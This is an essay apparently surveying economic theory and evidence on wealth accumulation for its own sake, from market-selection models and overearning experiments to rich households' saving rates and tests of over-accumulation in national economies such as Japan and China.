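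Someone who valued every extra pound equally, and nothing else, would take all-or-nothing bets and go broke, which complicates the idea that markets favour people who want money for its own sake. To survive, an investor who reinvests everything must also be cautious about risk. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, also reject the argument that reckless investors could survive as a group because a lucky few would grow rich enough to make up for the rest. That argument works only if we take the number of investors to infinity before we let time run. In a group of any fixed size, the reckless investors' share of wealth eventually vanishes.

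### Saving more can outweigh being right

In a market, the odds depend on how other people bet. Blume and Easley studied this case in 1992. In their model, investors buy securities that each pay out in one state of the world, such as a wet or a dry summer. Suppose an investor has wealth *W*, keeps a share *k* of it invested, and puts a share *a* of that investment into the security for a wet summer, which costs *q*. After a wet summer she has *kaW*/*q*. Everyone pays the same price *q*, so when we compare two investors it cancels out, and the ratio of their wealth changes by a factor of

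*k*₁*a*₁ / *k*₂*a*₂.

An investor therefore needs both a high saving rate and accurate bets to have the highest expected growth in the logarithm of wealth share. If she has the highest saving rate and divides her bets according to the true probabilities, and no other investor matches her on both, she eventually owns all the wealth and prices reflect only her behaviour. An investor who follows Kelly's rule but saves at a lower rate than others is not guaranteed this outcome.

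How much investors save can matter more than how accurate their beliefs are. Suppose the true chance of a wet summer is 60 per cent. Ada knows this and divides her money 60 to 40, but each year she keeps only 96 per cent of her wealth invested. Ben wrongly thinks the chances are even and divides his money equally, but he keeps all of it invested. Ben's mistake costs him about 2 per cent a year relative to Ada, while his saving gains him about 4 per cent. In the long run he will own nearly everything, even if he never learns the right odds.

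*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* assigns a survival index to investors who weigh present against future consumption. The index is the logarithm of the investor's discount factor, which measures patience, minus a measure of how far the investor's beliefs are from the truth. In economies that meet certain conditions, anyone whose index is below the highest eventually vanishes. But the paper measures survival by consumption, so a pure accumulator, who never consumes anything, would count as having vanished from the start, however rich he became. The index is evidence about patient people who spend a little, and we need a simpler calculation for someone who never spends.

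Suppose a pure accumulator and a spender earn the same return, but the spender consumes 4 per cent of her wealth each year. The ratio of the accumulator's wealth to the spender's grows by a factor of 1/0.96 a year, or about 59-fold in 100 years. If the accumulator starts with 1 per cent of their combined wealth, he will have about 37 per cent after a century and 97 per cent after two.

The spender need not become poor. If both earn 5 per cent, her wealth still grows by 0.8 per cent a year and more than doubles in a century, even though she spends 4 per cent of it every year. The result also depends heavily on her saving rate. If she kept 99 per cent instead of 96, the accumulator's share would rise only from 1 per cent to 2.7 per cent in the first hundred years. If she still kept 96 per cent, she would need to earn about 9.4 per cent, while he earned 5, to keep her share from shrinking.

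The return cancels out of this calculation if both investors earn the same one. As the accumulator's share grows, his firms may struggle to find customers, since he buys nothing for himself. This may lower his return, but if it lowers the other investor's equally, his wealth keeps growing relative to hers. To prevent this, something must lower his return more than hers, such as a tax on large fortunes or a fund so big that its own purchases push up prices.

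### The most patient household

The economist Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that a society whose members differ in patience would divide into two classes, with the thrifty living in bliss and the improvident at subsistence level. Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. In his model, households earn wages and can own capital but cannot borrow against future wages. In the long-run steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

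Suppose one household will postpone spending for a return of at least 3 per cent a year, while another requires 5 per cent. As the economy builds more machines, each additional one earns less. When the return falls below 5 per cent, the second household starts to spend its capital. The first keeps investing until the return reaches 3 per cent, at which point it owns all the machines and consumes everything they earn. So the more patient household wins in this model, but it isn't a pure accumulator, because it eventually stops adding to its capital in order to consume.

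A pure accumulator who joined this economy would keep investing after returns fell below 3 per cent, and the patient household would in turn spend its capital. But if the economy still needed workers, and their number and the technology stayed the same, he too would eventually have to stop, because an additional machine would produce only enough to replace its own wear and its net return would be zero. Economists call this level of capital the *golden rule* level, because it gives the highest consumption the economy can sustain. With competitive wages, all of that consumption would go to the workers, so his accumulation would have raised their wages to the highest sustainable level. He could continue without limit only if returns stopped falling, as they might if machines could replace the workers.

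### Where selection fails

The market does not always select as these models suggest. Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, conclude that competition favours people with correct beliefs if markets are complete, everyone is equally patient and total consumption stays within bounds. Markets are complete if people can trade on every possible event, so a well-informed investor can always bet against a mistaken one. Selection can fail if some of these bets are unavailable, if consumption grows too fast, or if people with wrong beliefs are more patient.

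In many of these failures, saving more still helps an investor survive. Suppose optimists bid up the price of shares, and better-informed investors have no way to bet on a fall. Those investors may reasonably decide that shares are too expensive and spend more of their money now. The optimists, though wrong, then grow richer because they save more. Other results show that patience does not guarantee survival. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* reports an example by Beker and Chattopadhyay in which the only assets are money and one risky asset, and the market drives out a patient trader with correct beliefs.

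In a growing economy, a patient person who expects to be much richer in thirty years may see little point in saving today, while a less patient person may save more because an extra pound will still matter to her when she is rich. A complete market favours whichever of them makes choices that grow her wealth faster, and that may be the less patient one.

### A distant end looks the same

Blume and Easley compare investors' rules of behaviour to the traits an organism displays, rather than to its genes. An investor's preferences affect her wealth only through what they lead her to do, so it is hard for selection to favour accumulation as a final end. Among Weber's putters-out, for example, some reinvested because they liked earning and others only because they had to.

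Suppose two funds each begin with £1 million and hold the same investments, which return 4 per cent a year. One must reinvest everything forever, and the other must reinvest everything for 200 years and then build hospitals. Each would have about £2.5 billion after 200 years, and their accounts would be identical until then. If these funds replaced the accumulator and the spender in the earlier calculation, the ratio of their wealth would remain one to one over that period.

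Some writers on the far future apply this reasoning beyond finance. Whatever people want the future to contain, they have reason to survive and gather resources first, so competition should favour patience rather than any particular goal. For example, two civilizations might send self-copying probes to other galaxies. One wants only to expand, while the other wants to fill the galaxies with happy people once it has reached them. The second civilization's probes must carry extra instructions. If the extra load slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would be only a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years. The delay would matter in an endless race, but cosmic expansion limits how many galaxies anyone can ever reach, so the second civilization can start building once there are none left to claim.

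Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models donors who differ in patience but care about the same cause, such as a public clinic that benefits from a donation whoever makes it. In the simplest versions of the model, the impatient donor pays for the clinic's early years and the patient donor takes over when that money runs out. Until then, the patient donor can do more good by investing than by giving. During those years the patient donor's fund grows just like a pure accumulator's, although its whole purpose is to pay for the clinic.

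Trammell also finds that less patient donors gain from moving first. They can spend freely now, knowing that a more patient donor will fund the clinic later. Rivals of a pure accumulator can't do this, because he will never pay for anything they want done. Sharing an end with others is a disadvantage in this respect, since it leaves the patient donor with more to do later, but it doesn't slow the fund's growth in the meantime.

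The two funds are tied only until the second spends its money on hospitals. The first then holds all the remaining capital, so over a longer period the fund that accumulates for its own sake ends up with more. But the second fund hasn't failed by its own standard, since its goal was to provide hospitals.

Choosing when to spend the money may be difficult, though. If the fund wanted to build as many hospitals as possible and did not care when, it would have reason to keep waiting, like Carroll's tailor, whenever its money was growing faster than building costs. Without a deadline or a limit to growth, such as the last reachable galaxy, a patient agent may accumulate forever even though it has another goal.

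### The costs of wanting something else

The argument for a tie assumes that an agent can keep a distant end without accumulating any less. Real agents may find this difficult. The hospital fund's trustees will see people dying now for lack of treatment, and they may decide to help a few. If they spend an extra half of one per cent of the fund each year, a pure accumulator will be 2.7 times as rich as the fund after 200 years and about 150 times as rich after 1,000. The trustees could also spend the whole fund early. If there is a 1 per cent chance of this each year, the fund has only a 13 per cent chance of lasting 200 years.

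Working out what to do may also take effort. An owner who likes growth for its own sake will invest without much thought, while one who wants hospitals in two centuries has to see that building a factory today will help, and may get this wrong or refuse on principle. Owners who directly desire growth could then outcompete the others because their desire is simpler to act on. This explanation is plausible for animals, which mostly have drives to eat and reproduce rather than long-term plans. The advantage shrinks as agents get better at planning.

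*On Evolved Values* argues more generally that evolution selects against ends other than reproduction. If an act reduces the long-term reproduction of whatever caused it, fewer descendants will be inclined to act that way. On this view, our descendants "will mainly value reproduction" unless evolution is stopped or slowed almost to a halt. That would require a strong government of the whole civilization, and it would work only until the civilization met others.

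This argument is persuasive about acts that use up resources, such as the trustees' early spending, but less so about values. An agent that reproduces now in order to build hospitals later hasn't sacrificed anything yet, so selection has had no chance to remove its aim of building them. Descendants who behave as if they valued only reproduction might value many different things. The philosopher Nick Land's claim that selection makes intelligence its own end has the same problem, since equally intelligent agents with different ends could leave equally many successors. If the competition never ended, however, an agent with another end would have to either postpone it forever or spend on it and fall behind, and *On Evolved Values* would be right about the agents that chose to spend.

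Holding to a purpose can be difficult even for agents without distant ends. The first fund also needs trustees, who may be tempted to spend its money on their children, favourite charities or house repairs. Its rule against spending gives them no more reason to resist than the hospital fund's rule does, and perhaps less, because nobody is waiting for the money. If the hospital trustees misused their fund, future patients, or officials acting for them, might go to court. Donors might also give to the hospital fund but not to the first. The law might treat a fund with a purpose more favourably too, since some legal systems limit how long a trust may accumulate its income.

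## Experiments and household data on people who earn more than they spend

Markets can reward people who reinvest everything even if nobody wants wealth for its own sake. Philosophers and psychologists have suggested several ways a person could develop that desire. Experimenters have tested parts of these suggestions with points and chocolates, and economists have looked for signs of the desire in the savings of rich households.

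### How money could become an end in one mind

In chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill defends the view that people ultimately desire nothing but happiness. Misers seem to refute him, since they would rather have money than use it. Mill grants that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of "glittering pebbles", and he explains the miser by the association between money and the pleasures it buys. For example, a child learns that coins bring sweets, and later that they bring books and holidays. Eventually she enjoys just having the coins, and money has become part of her happiness instead of a means to it.

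Mill thought that people who come to want a means for itself are happy, or expect to be, just from having it, and unhappy if they fail to get it. So someone who wants money for itself should be sorry when he has to stop earning, even if he had no plans for the extra money.

Georg Simmel, in *The Philosophy of Money* (1900), explains why people come to treat money as an end more than they do hammers or train tickets. Anyone carrying out a long plan has to concentrate on the next step and may lose sight of the goal, and in a modern economy the next step is usually to get money. Simmel calls money the absolute means because it has no use of its own and serves almost any purpose, and he thinks people treat it as a final purpose for the same reason. His miser enjoys being able to buy things but never buys them. Money has no qualities that could disappoint its owner, as a coat might by fitting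 badly or wearing out. The miser's pleasure still depends conceptually on other people's ends.

In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed a more general idea, the functional autonomy of motives, which holds that an adult's motive can outlive the need that first produced it. A sailor who went to sea to earn a living may become a wealthy banker and still long for the sea. Allport saw the miser who keeps adding to a useless hoard as a similar case. If he was right, a woman who saved for forty years because she feared poverty might still be saving at eighty, even though her pension covers everything she needs.

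*Effects of Money on Utilitarian and Deontological Inclinations in Moral Judgments* summarises two theories of why money motivates people, which Stephen Lea and Paul Webley contrasted. According to the tool theory, people want money because it helps them get what they need. The drug theory adds that money can act on the brain's reward mechanisms like a drug, without bringing the benefits for which those mechanisms evolved. The comparison with drugs is a metaphor, and both theories can explain why people work for wages. They differ about someone whose extra money will never buy anything he wants, since he would be expected to stop earning it if he used money only as a tool.

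### Points and chocolates

In *Medium Maximization* (2003), Hsee and three colleagues studied tokens, such as points, that people receive for their effort and can trade for something they want. In one experiment, described in AcaWiki's *Medium maximization*, students could work for six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream or seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. About three-quarters chose the shorter task. A separate group chose between the same tasks but received 60 points for the shorter one or 100 for the longer one. They could trade 50 to 99 points for the vanilla or 100 points for the pistachio. More than half chose the longer task and traded their points for pistachio.

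The points gave the students no new options, yet many worked longer for a flavour that most people like less. Some may have assumed the pistachio was better because it required more points, as shoppers do with higher-priced wine, though this is less likely with familiar flavours. Spiller and Ariely (2020) cite this work as evidence that a medium distracts people from what they will finally consume.

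*Medium Maximization* also found that points can make an uncertain reward look certain, or a diminishing return look constant. The last effect is the most relevant to accumulation. Suppose each hour of overtime pays £20. The first £20 might buy a family a meal out and the fiftieth something they would hardly miss, but the payslip shows the same gain for both. The students in the ice cream experiment did not want points as a final end, though, since they exchanged them at once. They used the number of points as a guide to what they wanted, and it was a poor guide.

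*Overearning* (Hsee and colleagues, 2013) tests whether people keep earning a reward they cannot use, in an experiment that imitates working life on a small scale. According to the description quoted by MindBlog (2013), participants sat alone at a computer wearing a headset and went through two five-minute phases. In the first phase, they could listen to music or press a key that interrupted it with an unpleasant noise, which Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) likens to sawing wood. Fast earners got a chocolate for every 20 noises and slow earners got one for every 120. In the second phase, participants could eat what they had earned, and they knew from the start that they could not take any leftovers home.

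The fast earners earned 10.74 chocolates on average and ate 4.26. The slow earners earned about 2.5. These averages imply that the fast earners listened to the noise about 215 times and the slow earners about 300 times. A fast earner who wanted four chocolates could have stopped after 80 noises. The researchers describe the two groups as doing about the same amount of work, although the fast earners earned six times as much for each noise. They conclude that people work "until feeling tired rather than until having enough", which they call mindless accumulation.

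The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* reports that a separate group of people, after hearing the procedure, thought four chocolates would be the best number. According to HuffPost, the participants themselves predicted that they would eat 3.75. If the fast earners had already made that estimate, a failure to think about how much they could eat cannot explain why they overearned.

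In another experiment, though, people earned far less when they first thought about how much they wanted. Participants earned jokes, which then appeared on a screen over a fixed three minutes. The best number to earn was 6.6 on average, because with more than that the jokes went by too quickly to enjoy. People who started working right away earned 11.3 jokes. Those first asked how many they wanted earned 6.9 and were happier at the end.

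The researchers also tested a limit on earnings. Participants earned a chocolate for every 10 noises, and when they reached 12 chocolates, some learned that they could not earn any more. These participants could keep listening to the noise, but they listened to less of it and more of the music than people without a limit. They also said they felt happier.

So the participants probably did not want chocolates for their own sake. Asking a pure accumulator how many she wanted would not slow her down, because she would say as many as possible. On Mill's account, people should also be unhappier when they reach a limit, not happier. Simmel's remark about attention fits better, since the participants seem to have concentrated on the next chocolate and lost sight of how many they could eat.

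The psychologist Andy Lattal, in Aubrey Daniels' *Overearning?*, argues that the experiment shows only that college students earned more chocolates than they ate. People repeat what rewards them, so something about the procedure must have rewarded the students for pressing the key, and the researchers did not find out what. The experiment with the limit partly addresses this objection. People who could no longer earn chocolates pressed the key less, so they probably did not enjoy the pressing itself. They may have enjoyed watching the total rise, which would be a small example of the drug theory. Lattal also doubts that ratings on a scale measure happiness well. Independent replications of these experiments are hard to find.

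A more serious problem is that a five-minute experiment may not represent a lifetime of earning. The researchers deliberately removed every sensible reason to earn more than one can use, such as preparing for emergencies or providing for children. This makes it easier to call the surplus a mistake, but those reasons remain in real life. Leftover chocolates became worthless to the participants within minutes, whereas leftover money may be useful for decades. People also have years to notice that they are earning too much, though they have the same years to make it a habit. Hsee says only that the result may apply outside the laboratory, and he would like other researchers to test it there.

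Output per hour in the United States more than quadrupled between 1950 and 2012, while the average working year fell only from 1,963 hours to 1,790. But people may have worked those hours to pay for larger houses and better medical care, so we can't tell from working hours alone whether they earned more than they used. To find that out, we have to look at what they saved.

### What rich households save

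Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004), in *Do the Rich Save More?*, compared households aged 30 to 59 in three American surveys, one of which measured the change in each household's wealth between 1983 and 1989. By that measure, the median saving rate was 1 per cent of income in the lowest fifth by income, 24 per cent in the highest fifth, 37 per cent in the top 5 per cent and 51 per cent in the top 1 per cent. Money given away does not count as saving here, because it is no longer part of the household's wealth.

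The last figure comes from only about a hundred households, and its margin of error is roughly 22 percentage points either way. High earners may also be people having an unusually good year, such as a salesman who has just received a large bonus and is saving it for years when he earns less. To allow for this, Dynan and colleagues predicted each household's 1988 income from its 1982 income. The top 1 per cent by predicted income still saved about 46 per cent.

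Some of this saving required no decision to save. If a family owns £10 million of shares and their price rises by 5 per cent, the family becomes £500,000 richer without putting anything aside. In another of the surveys, the top fifth saved 19 per cent of their income when saving was measured by the change in their wealth, but 14 per cent when such gains were excluded. *Do the Rich Really Save More?*, a Boston Fed paper, used data from 2022 to compare households' wealth with their lifetime earnings. Wealth was consistently high relative to lifetime earnings only in the top one or two tenths of earners. Excluding unrealised capital gains (increases in the value of assets that people have not sold) reduced the difference but did not remove it.

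*A Theory of Saving under Risk Preference Dynamics* (Ma, Song and Toda, 2025) cites an estimate by Mian and colleagues that the wealthiest 1 per cent of Americans saved about 43 per cent of their disposable income in the 1980s and now save over 54 per cent.

So even these households typically spend or give away nearly half of their income, though that can be a small part of their wealth. Suppose a couple have £100 million and an after-tax income of £5 million, all from investments. If they save 54 per cent of that income, they spend or give away £2.3 million a year, or 2.3 per cent of their wealth. They are not pure accumulators, but their fortune grows by £2.7 million a year.

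### Putting wealth in the utility function

In the standard *life-cycle model*, people save while they work to spend after they retire. In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, Christopher Carroll (2000) found that this model could not explain the largest fortunes. Even when he assumed that people cared about the future as much as the present and saved against bad luck, the richest households in the model had far less wealth than the richest real ones.

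He also gives a reason to doubt that they are saving to spend. Bill Gates was then worth about $40 billion. At a return of 10 per cent, he would have had to spend almost $11 million a day to stop his wealth from growing. Houses and paintings would not count, because they are also wealth, so he would have had to spend it on things like meals, flights and parties.

Carroll therefore suggested that people get satisfaction from wealth as well as from consumption, and he named the idea after Weber's spirit of capitalism. Economists write the total as

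*u*(*c*) + *v*(*w*),

where *c* is what a person consumes and *w* is the wealth she keeps. In Carroll's worked example, the person divides a lifetime's resources between the two, and her satisfaction is

−1/*c* + ln(1 + *w*).

She should spend until an extra pound spent is worth the same to her as an extra pound kept, which happens when *c*² = 1 + *w*, with money measured in millions. Someone with £1 million spends all of it. Someone with £5 million spends £2 million and keeps £3 million, or 60 per cent. Someone with £109 million spends £10 million and keeps 91 per cent. As she gets richer, she spends more, but the share she keeps approaches 100 per cent.

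This does not require great love of money. In the example, the value of an extra pound of spending falls so quickly that even a mild liking for wealth eventually outweighs it. But the liking must not fade as fast. Ma and Toda (2025), in *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption*, work out the exact condition. Suppose an extra pound of consumption is worth 1/*c*^γ and an extra pound of wealth is worth a constant times 1/*w*^δ. If δ is smaller than γ, then at high levels of wealth consumption grows in proportion to

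*w*^(δ/γ),

so the share of wealth consumed shrinks towards zero. If the two are equal, the desire for wealth lowers the share that people consume, but under ordinary conditions the share does not shrink to zero. If δ is larger, the desire for wealth makes no difference at the very top, however strong it is lower down.

Ma and Toda set δ/γ at about 0.41, based on the distributions of wealth and consumption. Someone with 100 times as much wealth would then consume only about 6.7 times as much. If a person with £10 million spent £300,000 a year, a person with £1 billion would spend about £2 million. With this value, their model fits the actual distribution of wealth better than one without a desire for wealth, though it still understates the wealth of the top 1 per cent. But a good fit is weak evidence about motives, because the economists chose the formula to produce high saving among the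 richest. Carroll himself quotes the economist Joan Robinson's complaint that utility theory is circular.

In other models, people who care only about consumption behave the same way. *A Theory of the Saving Rate of the Rich* (2020) shows that saving rates can approach 100 per cent with ordinary preferences. Ma and Toda say this requires special conditions, such as very risky investments, that other researchers consider unrealistic.

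Ma, Song and Toda give a different explanation, based on changes in people's attitudes to risk. In their model, a person who becomes less averse to risk also tires less quickly of extra spending. A very rich woman who thinks this might happen to her next year has reason to keep almost all her money until then, since she may get much more out of it. While that possibility remains, she behaves like Keynes's tailor. Unlike him, she may spend more freely once she is as tolerant of risk as she can be.

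### Telling the motives apart

Like the Calvinist and Catholic weavers, rich people may save equal amounts for different reasons. Ma and Toda prove that wanting to leave money at death can lead to the same saving as enjoying wealth while alive. Suppose a man has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year and wants to leave a large estate, but gets no pleasure from holding wealth. A woman doesn't care what she leaves, but each year she gets about 2.6 per cent as much satisfaction from holding her fortune as he would get from leaving the same amount. If they are equally patient after allowing for his chance of dying, they will make identical decisions about how much to consume.

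Carroll makes a similar point about other motives. The oil magnate H. L. Hunt said that money was "just a way of keeping score". Cornelius Vanderbilt thought that giving away his surplus would mean giving away control, and other rich people say they are saving to set up a foundation. These purposes are very different, but each gives a person a reason to want more money, however much they already have. To tell them apart, we need situations in which they lead to different choices.

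People who save only for their own old age should buy *annuities*, contracts that pay an income until death, or else run down their wealth as they get older. Carroll found that the average household over 65 held about 55 per cent of its wealth in its home and in forms such as Social Security that pay an income for life. The richest 1 per cent held 10 per cent of their wealth in these forms, and their wealth did not noticeably fall with age. Annuities may be poor value, and they provide no large sum for an emergency, so not running down wealth is stronger evidence of other motives for saving than not buying annuities.

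Rich old people might be keeping their savings in case they need expensive care. Dynan and colleagues think this fear helps explain why old people in general do not run down their savings. But it can't explain why the rich save a larger share, because medical costs are a greater danger to people with low incomes. A billion pounds is also probably more than any treatment would cost. A good test would be whether old people start to spend their savings when they get insurance that covers all their care.

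Dynan and colleagues found no significant difference in saving between people with and without children, although those without should save less if people save for their children. Carroll reports that 23 per cent of wealthy old people with children said they had spent more than their income in the past year, compared with essentially none of those without. His sample of childless people was small, and parents may have counted gifts to their children as spending. In a 1992 survey, only 2 per cent of the richest households named leaving an inheritance as their main reason for saving, and 4 per cent put it among their top five. Childless people may still want to leave money to a niece or a hospital, so these findings are stronger evidence against the idea that people save for their children than against the idea that they save to leave bequests in general.

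The timing of gifts is more informative. *Utility from Accumulation* (Kaplow 2009) separates the satisfaction of having money from that of giving it, during life or at death. The more someone enjoys having wealth, the less she consumes and gives away while alive, and the more she leaves when she dies. Someone who cares only about the recipients has good reasons to give earlier. A daughter usually needs help more when she buys her first home than when she is sixty. In the United States, a gift to charity also reduces the donor's income tax only if she makes it while alive. If she pays tax at 40 per cent and can deduct the whole gift, giving $1 million now saves her $400,000.

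Kaplow thinks that enjoyment of wealth could explain why rich people still keep so much of it until they die. They might also want to control the money, or fear that they will need it. We could separate the desire for control from the desire for ownership by seeing whether people give up their wealth for good when they can still decide how it is used, as some can by setting up a foundation. Someone who wanted only control would have little reason to refuse, but someone who wanted the money to be hers might. However, Kaplow suggests that people may still feel they own the money they put into trusts and foundations, so this test might not fully separate the two motives.

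Status is harder to detect from a single household's accounts. In one version of their model, Luo, Nie and Zou (2021), in *Wealth in the Utility Function and Consumption Inequality*, make a person's satisfaction depend on

*c* + *b*(*w* − *θw̄*),

where *w̄* is average wealth, *b* is how much she cares about wealth, and *θ* is how much she compares herself with others. An extra pound of wealth is worth *b* times as much to her as an extra pound of consumption, whatever *θ* is. So comparing herself with others doesn't change how she divides her next pound between the two. It changes how she feels when everyone gets richer. If *θ* is 1 and everybody gains £1 million, she gets no satisfaction from the extra wealth until she spends some of it. A person who wants status should also lose interest in wealth that nobody else can know about.

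Security is another possible motive. *Money attitudes, financial capabilities, and impulsiveness as predictors of wealth accumulation* describes people for whom money is "a kind of emotional lifejacket" against anxiety. Like Hobbes's kings, they may never feel they have enough, but their final end is safety or peace of mind.

The clearest example of someone who wants wealth for its own sake would be a person who has no heirs, plans no gifts, has her medical costs fully covered, keeps her fortune secret and never uses it to influence anyone, yet still refuses to spend it. Most other explanations for saving would not apply to her. Surveys are likely to find few such people, partly because they would have to reveal their fortunes.

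Even if few people have this desire, they may matter a great deal to the economy. Kaplow points out that people who enjoy accumulating will save more and probably work harder, so they should be more common among the rich than in the whole population. A survey of ordinary households could miss nearly all of them, and therefore a large share of the wealth.

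## Records of firms, long-lived trusts and whole economies

Household surveys may miss the few people who enjoy accumulating, but national accounts include the factories and houses that their savings pay for. Governments record how much of a country's yearly output people consume and how much they invest. Economists have used these records to study whether a country can build more capital than its people could ever benefit from.

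### The golden rule of saving

A country that saves more of its income can build more machines and so produce more. But machines wear out and a growing workforce needs more of them, so a larger stock takes more investment to maintain. The golden rule level of capital gives the highest consumption an economy can sustain. Above that level, an additional machine takes more output to maintain than it produces.

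The table shows the long-run outcome in a standard growth model where a third of income goes to the owners of capital. The figures are per worker, and the highest possible consumption is set at 100.

| Share of income saved | Output | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 116 | 93 |
| 33⅓ per cent | 150 | 100 |
| 50 per cent | 184 | 92 |
| 90 per cent | 246 | 25 |
| 100 per cent | 260 | 0 |

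If people save half their income instead of a third, they produce 22 per cent more but consume 8 per cent less, because the upkeep of the larger capital stock takes more than the extra output. In this model, the golden rule, which the economist Edmund Phelps named in 1961, is to save a third of income. At that saving rate, the return on capital equals the growth rate of the economy. If the return is 2 per cent and the economy grows by 3 per cent, each £100 of capital earns £2 a year but needs £3 of new investment to keep pace with the economy.

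*Over-accumulation*, or dynamic inefficiency, means keeping capital above the golden rule level for ever. People who do this could let some machines wear out, consume what they would have spent on replacing them, and still have more to consume in every later year. People who save too little, by contrast, would have to consume less for a while to move from the first row of the table to the second, and they may reasonably decide that the later gain isn't worth it.

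A country of pure accumulators would be in the last row. But if only the owners of capital were pure accumulators, and workers spent all their wages, capital would rise no further than the golden rule level, as it did when a pure accumulator joined the patient household's economy. To over-accumulate, people also have to invest some of what they earn from work or land.

People may build too much capital without wanting it for its own sake. In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond described an economy in which people work when young and live on their savings when old. If they can save only by owning capital, they may together build too much of it, although each is saving sensibly for retirement. The old get their money back by selling their shares to the young, who will later do the same. Geerolf (2018) points out in *Reassessing Dynamic Efficiency* that this can happen even when markets work perfectly,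 as long as people expect the economy to go on for ever.

### Does capital pay out more than it absorbs?

We could test whether a country has too much capital by comparing the return on capital with the growth rate, but the answer depends on which return we choose. Accounting profits in the United States suggested a return of about 10 per cent, far above the growth rate. Treasury bills, which are loans to the government, paid 0.3 per cent a year after inflation between 1926 and 1986, far below the growth rate.

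Abel, Mankiw and colleagues (1989), in *Assessing Dynamic Efficiency*, avoided this choice by comparing what the owners of capital receive from production after paying wages with what people invest. This tests whether capital is "on net a spout or a sink". A country is not over-accumulating if its capital always pays out more than it absorbs, by at least some fixed fraction of its market value, and is over-accumulating if its capital always absorbs more. If the answer changes from year to year, the test is inconclusive.

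An example shows why a permanent sink is wasteful. Suppose machines last one year, every £1 invested returns £1.02 the next year, and the economy grows by 5 per cent a year. If people consume an extra £1 today instead of investing it, next year's output will be £1.02 lower. They can keep later consumption unchanged by investing £1.02 less next year and about £1.04 less the year after. The shortfall grows by 2 per cent a year while total investment grows by 5 per cent, so the shortfall becomes an ever smaller share of investment and nobody ever has to consume less to make up for the extra £1. If the return were 8 per cent, the shortfall would outgrow investment and people would eventually have to consume less.

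Abel and colleagues found that American capital paid out more than it absorbed in every year from 1929 to 1985, by more than 8 per cent of national product. In 1985, owners received 28 per cent of national product and investment was 16.5 per cent. Investment was never much more than two-thirds of what capital earned. Capital also paid out more than it absorbed in England, France, Germany, Italy, Canada and Japan in every year from 1960 to 1984. On these figures, the owners of capital in rich countries were, as a group, far from pure accumulators.

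Abel and colleagues acknowledge that profits include rent from land, which nobody produced by investing, and perhaps monopoly profits, but they judged both too small to change the result for the United States. No record, however long, can prove what will happen for ever. Barbie, Hagedorn and Kaul, in *Assessing Aggregate Tests of Efficiency for Dynamic Economies*, argue that the 1989 test relies on strong hidden assumptions about the future. They applied a different test and still found that the United States did not over-accumulate.

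Geerolf instead challenges the measurements used in 1989, which counted too much of the income of self-employed people as a return on capital. A dentist who owns her practice, for example, earns money from her own work as well as from her equipment, and Geerolf assigns two-thirds of such income to labour. The correction for land matters even more in crowded countries. Geerolf estimates that land rents in Japan are about 17 per cent of national income, while earlier work assumed 5 per cent from American data. In 1984, capital income in Japan was 38 per cent of national product and investment was 28 per cent. Subtracting 17 per cent for land rents leaves 21 per cent, which is less than investment, so the surplus becomes a deficit.

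After these corrections, none of the 16 countries that Geerolf examined clearly passes the test. Most don't clearly fail it either, because capital paid out more than it absorbed in some years and less in others. Only Japan and South Korea consistently invested more than their capital earned. South Korea may have been catching up with richer countries, which takes heavy investment for a few decades. Japan is the stronger case, though it depends on estimates of land values, which are hard to separate from the value of buildings.

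### Heavy investment in China

Even without these corrections, capital in China appears to absorb more than it pays out. Luo, Kinugasa and Kajitani (2018), in *Dynamic efficiency in world economy*, calculated capital income minus investment, as a share of national income, for most of the world's largest economies in this century. China's figure was minus 4.89 per cent, and the next lowest, India's, was plus 9.72 per cent. They estimate that China over-accumulated capital throughout 1992–2014.

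Luo and colleagues also followed France, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan over several decades. Capital paid out a lot when it was scarce after the war, much less during the years of rapid growth, and more again later. After corrections for land, labour and taxes, France, Japan and the United States all had periods when investment exceeded what capital earned, mainly between 1950 and 1985 in France's case. If this pattern is right, over-accumulation tends to be temporary. But five economies are a small sample, some of the corrections rest on assumed percentages, and Geerolf's figures show Japan still over-accumulating long after its boom ended.

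China has combined high investment with low consumption for a long time. *Counterintuitive facts regarding household saving in China* (Luo and Kinugasa, 2018) reports that investment rose from 35 to 46 per cent of national income between 1990 and 2015, while consumption, including the government's, fell from 64 to 52 per cent. *China’s failed quest to rebalance its economy* (The Star, 2026) reports that household consumption was 39.9 per cent of national income in 2024, almost exactly its share in 2005. The average among the rich countries of the OECD was 59 per cent in 2023, according to the Washington research institute CSIS (2025).

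China's premier, Wen Jiabao, complained in 2007 that the economy was unbalanced, and The Star later wrote that his warning had seemed to signal a move towards consumption. Households' share of the economy was no higher 17 years later, so heavy investment can persist even when a powerful government says it wants something else. But because the whole economy has grown, Chinese households consume far more than they did in 2005, unlike in Tugan-Baranovsky's imaginary economy, where consumption falls while output rises.

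Some economists doubt that China invests too much. Chen, in *Research on Economic Dynamic Efficiency of China*, applied the same cash-flow test and found no significant over-accumulation before 2008 and only a slight amount afterwards. Yicai Global's *Is China's Investment Really That Unproductive?* measures the productivity of investment by dividing the growth rate by the share of income invested. On this measure, China's productivity fell from 25 per cent in the early 2000s to 14 per cent but remained higher than in other countries. Because the measure attributes all growth to investment, including growth from better education and technology, it probably overstates the productivity of investment in a country that is catching up.

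Investment figures can also overstate accumulation, because not all the money spent becomes capital. Tervala and Watson (2026), in *Inefficiency unveiled*, estimate that only 43 per cent of China's spending on public investment adds to its capital stock. If a city pays £100 million for a bridge worth £43 million, the accounts still record £100 million of accumulation, although the other £57 million is wasted or becomes income that contractors can spend on themselves. China may therefore have less excess capital than its investment figures suggest, and more spending that benefited neither future production nor ordinary consumers.

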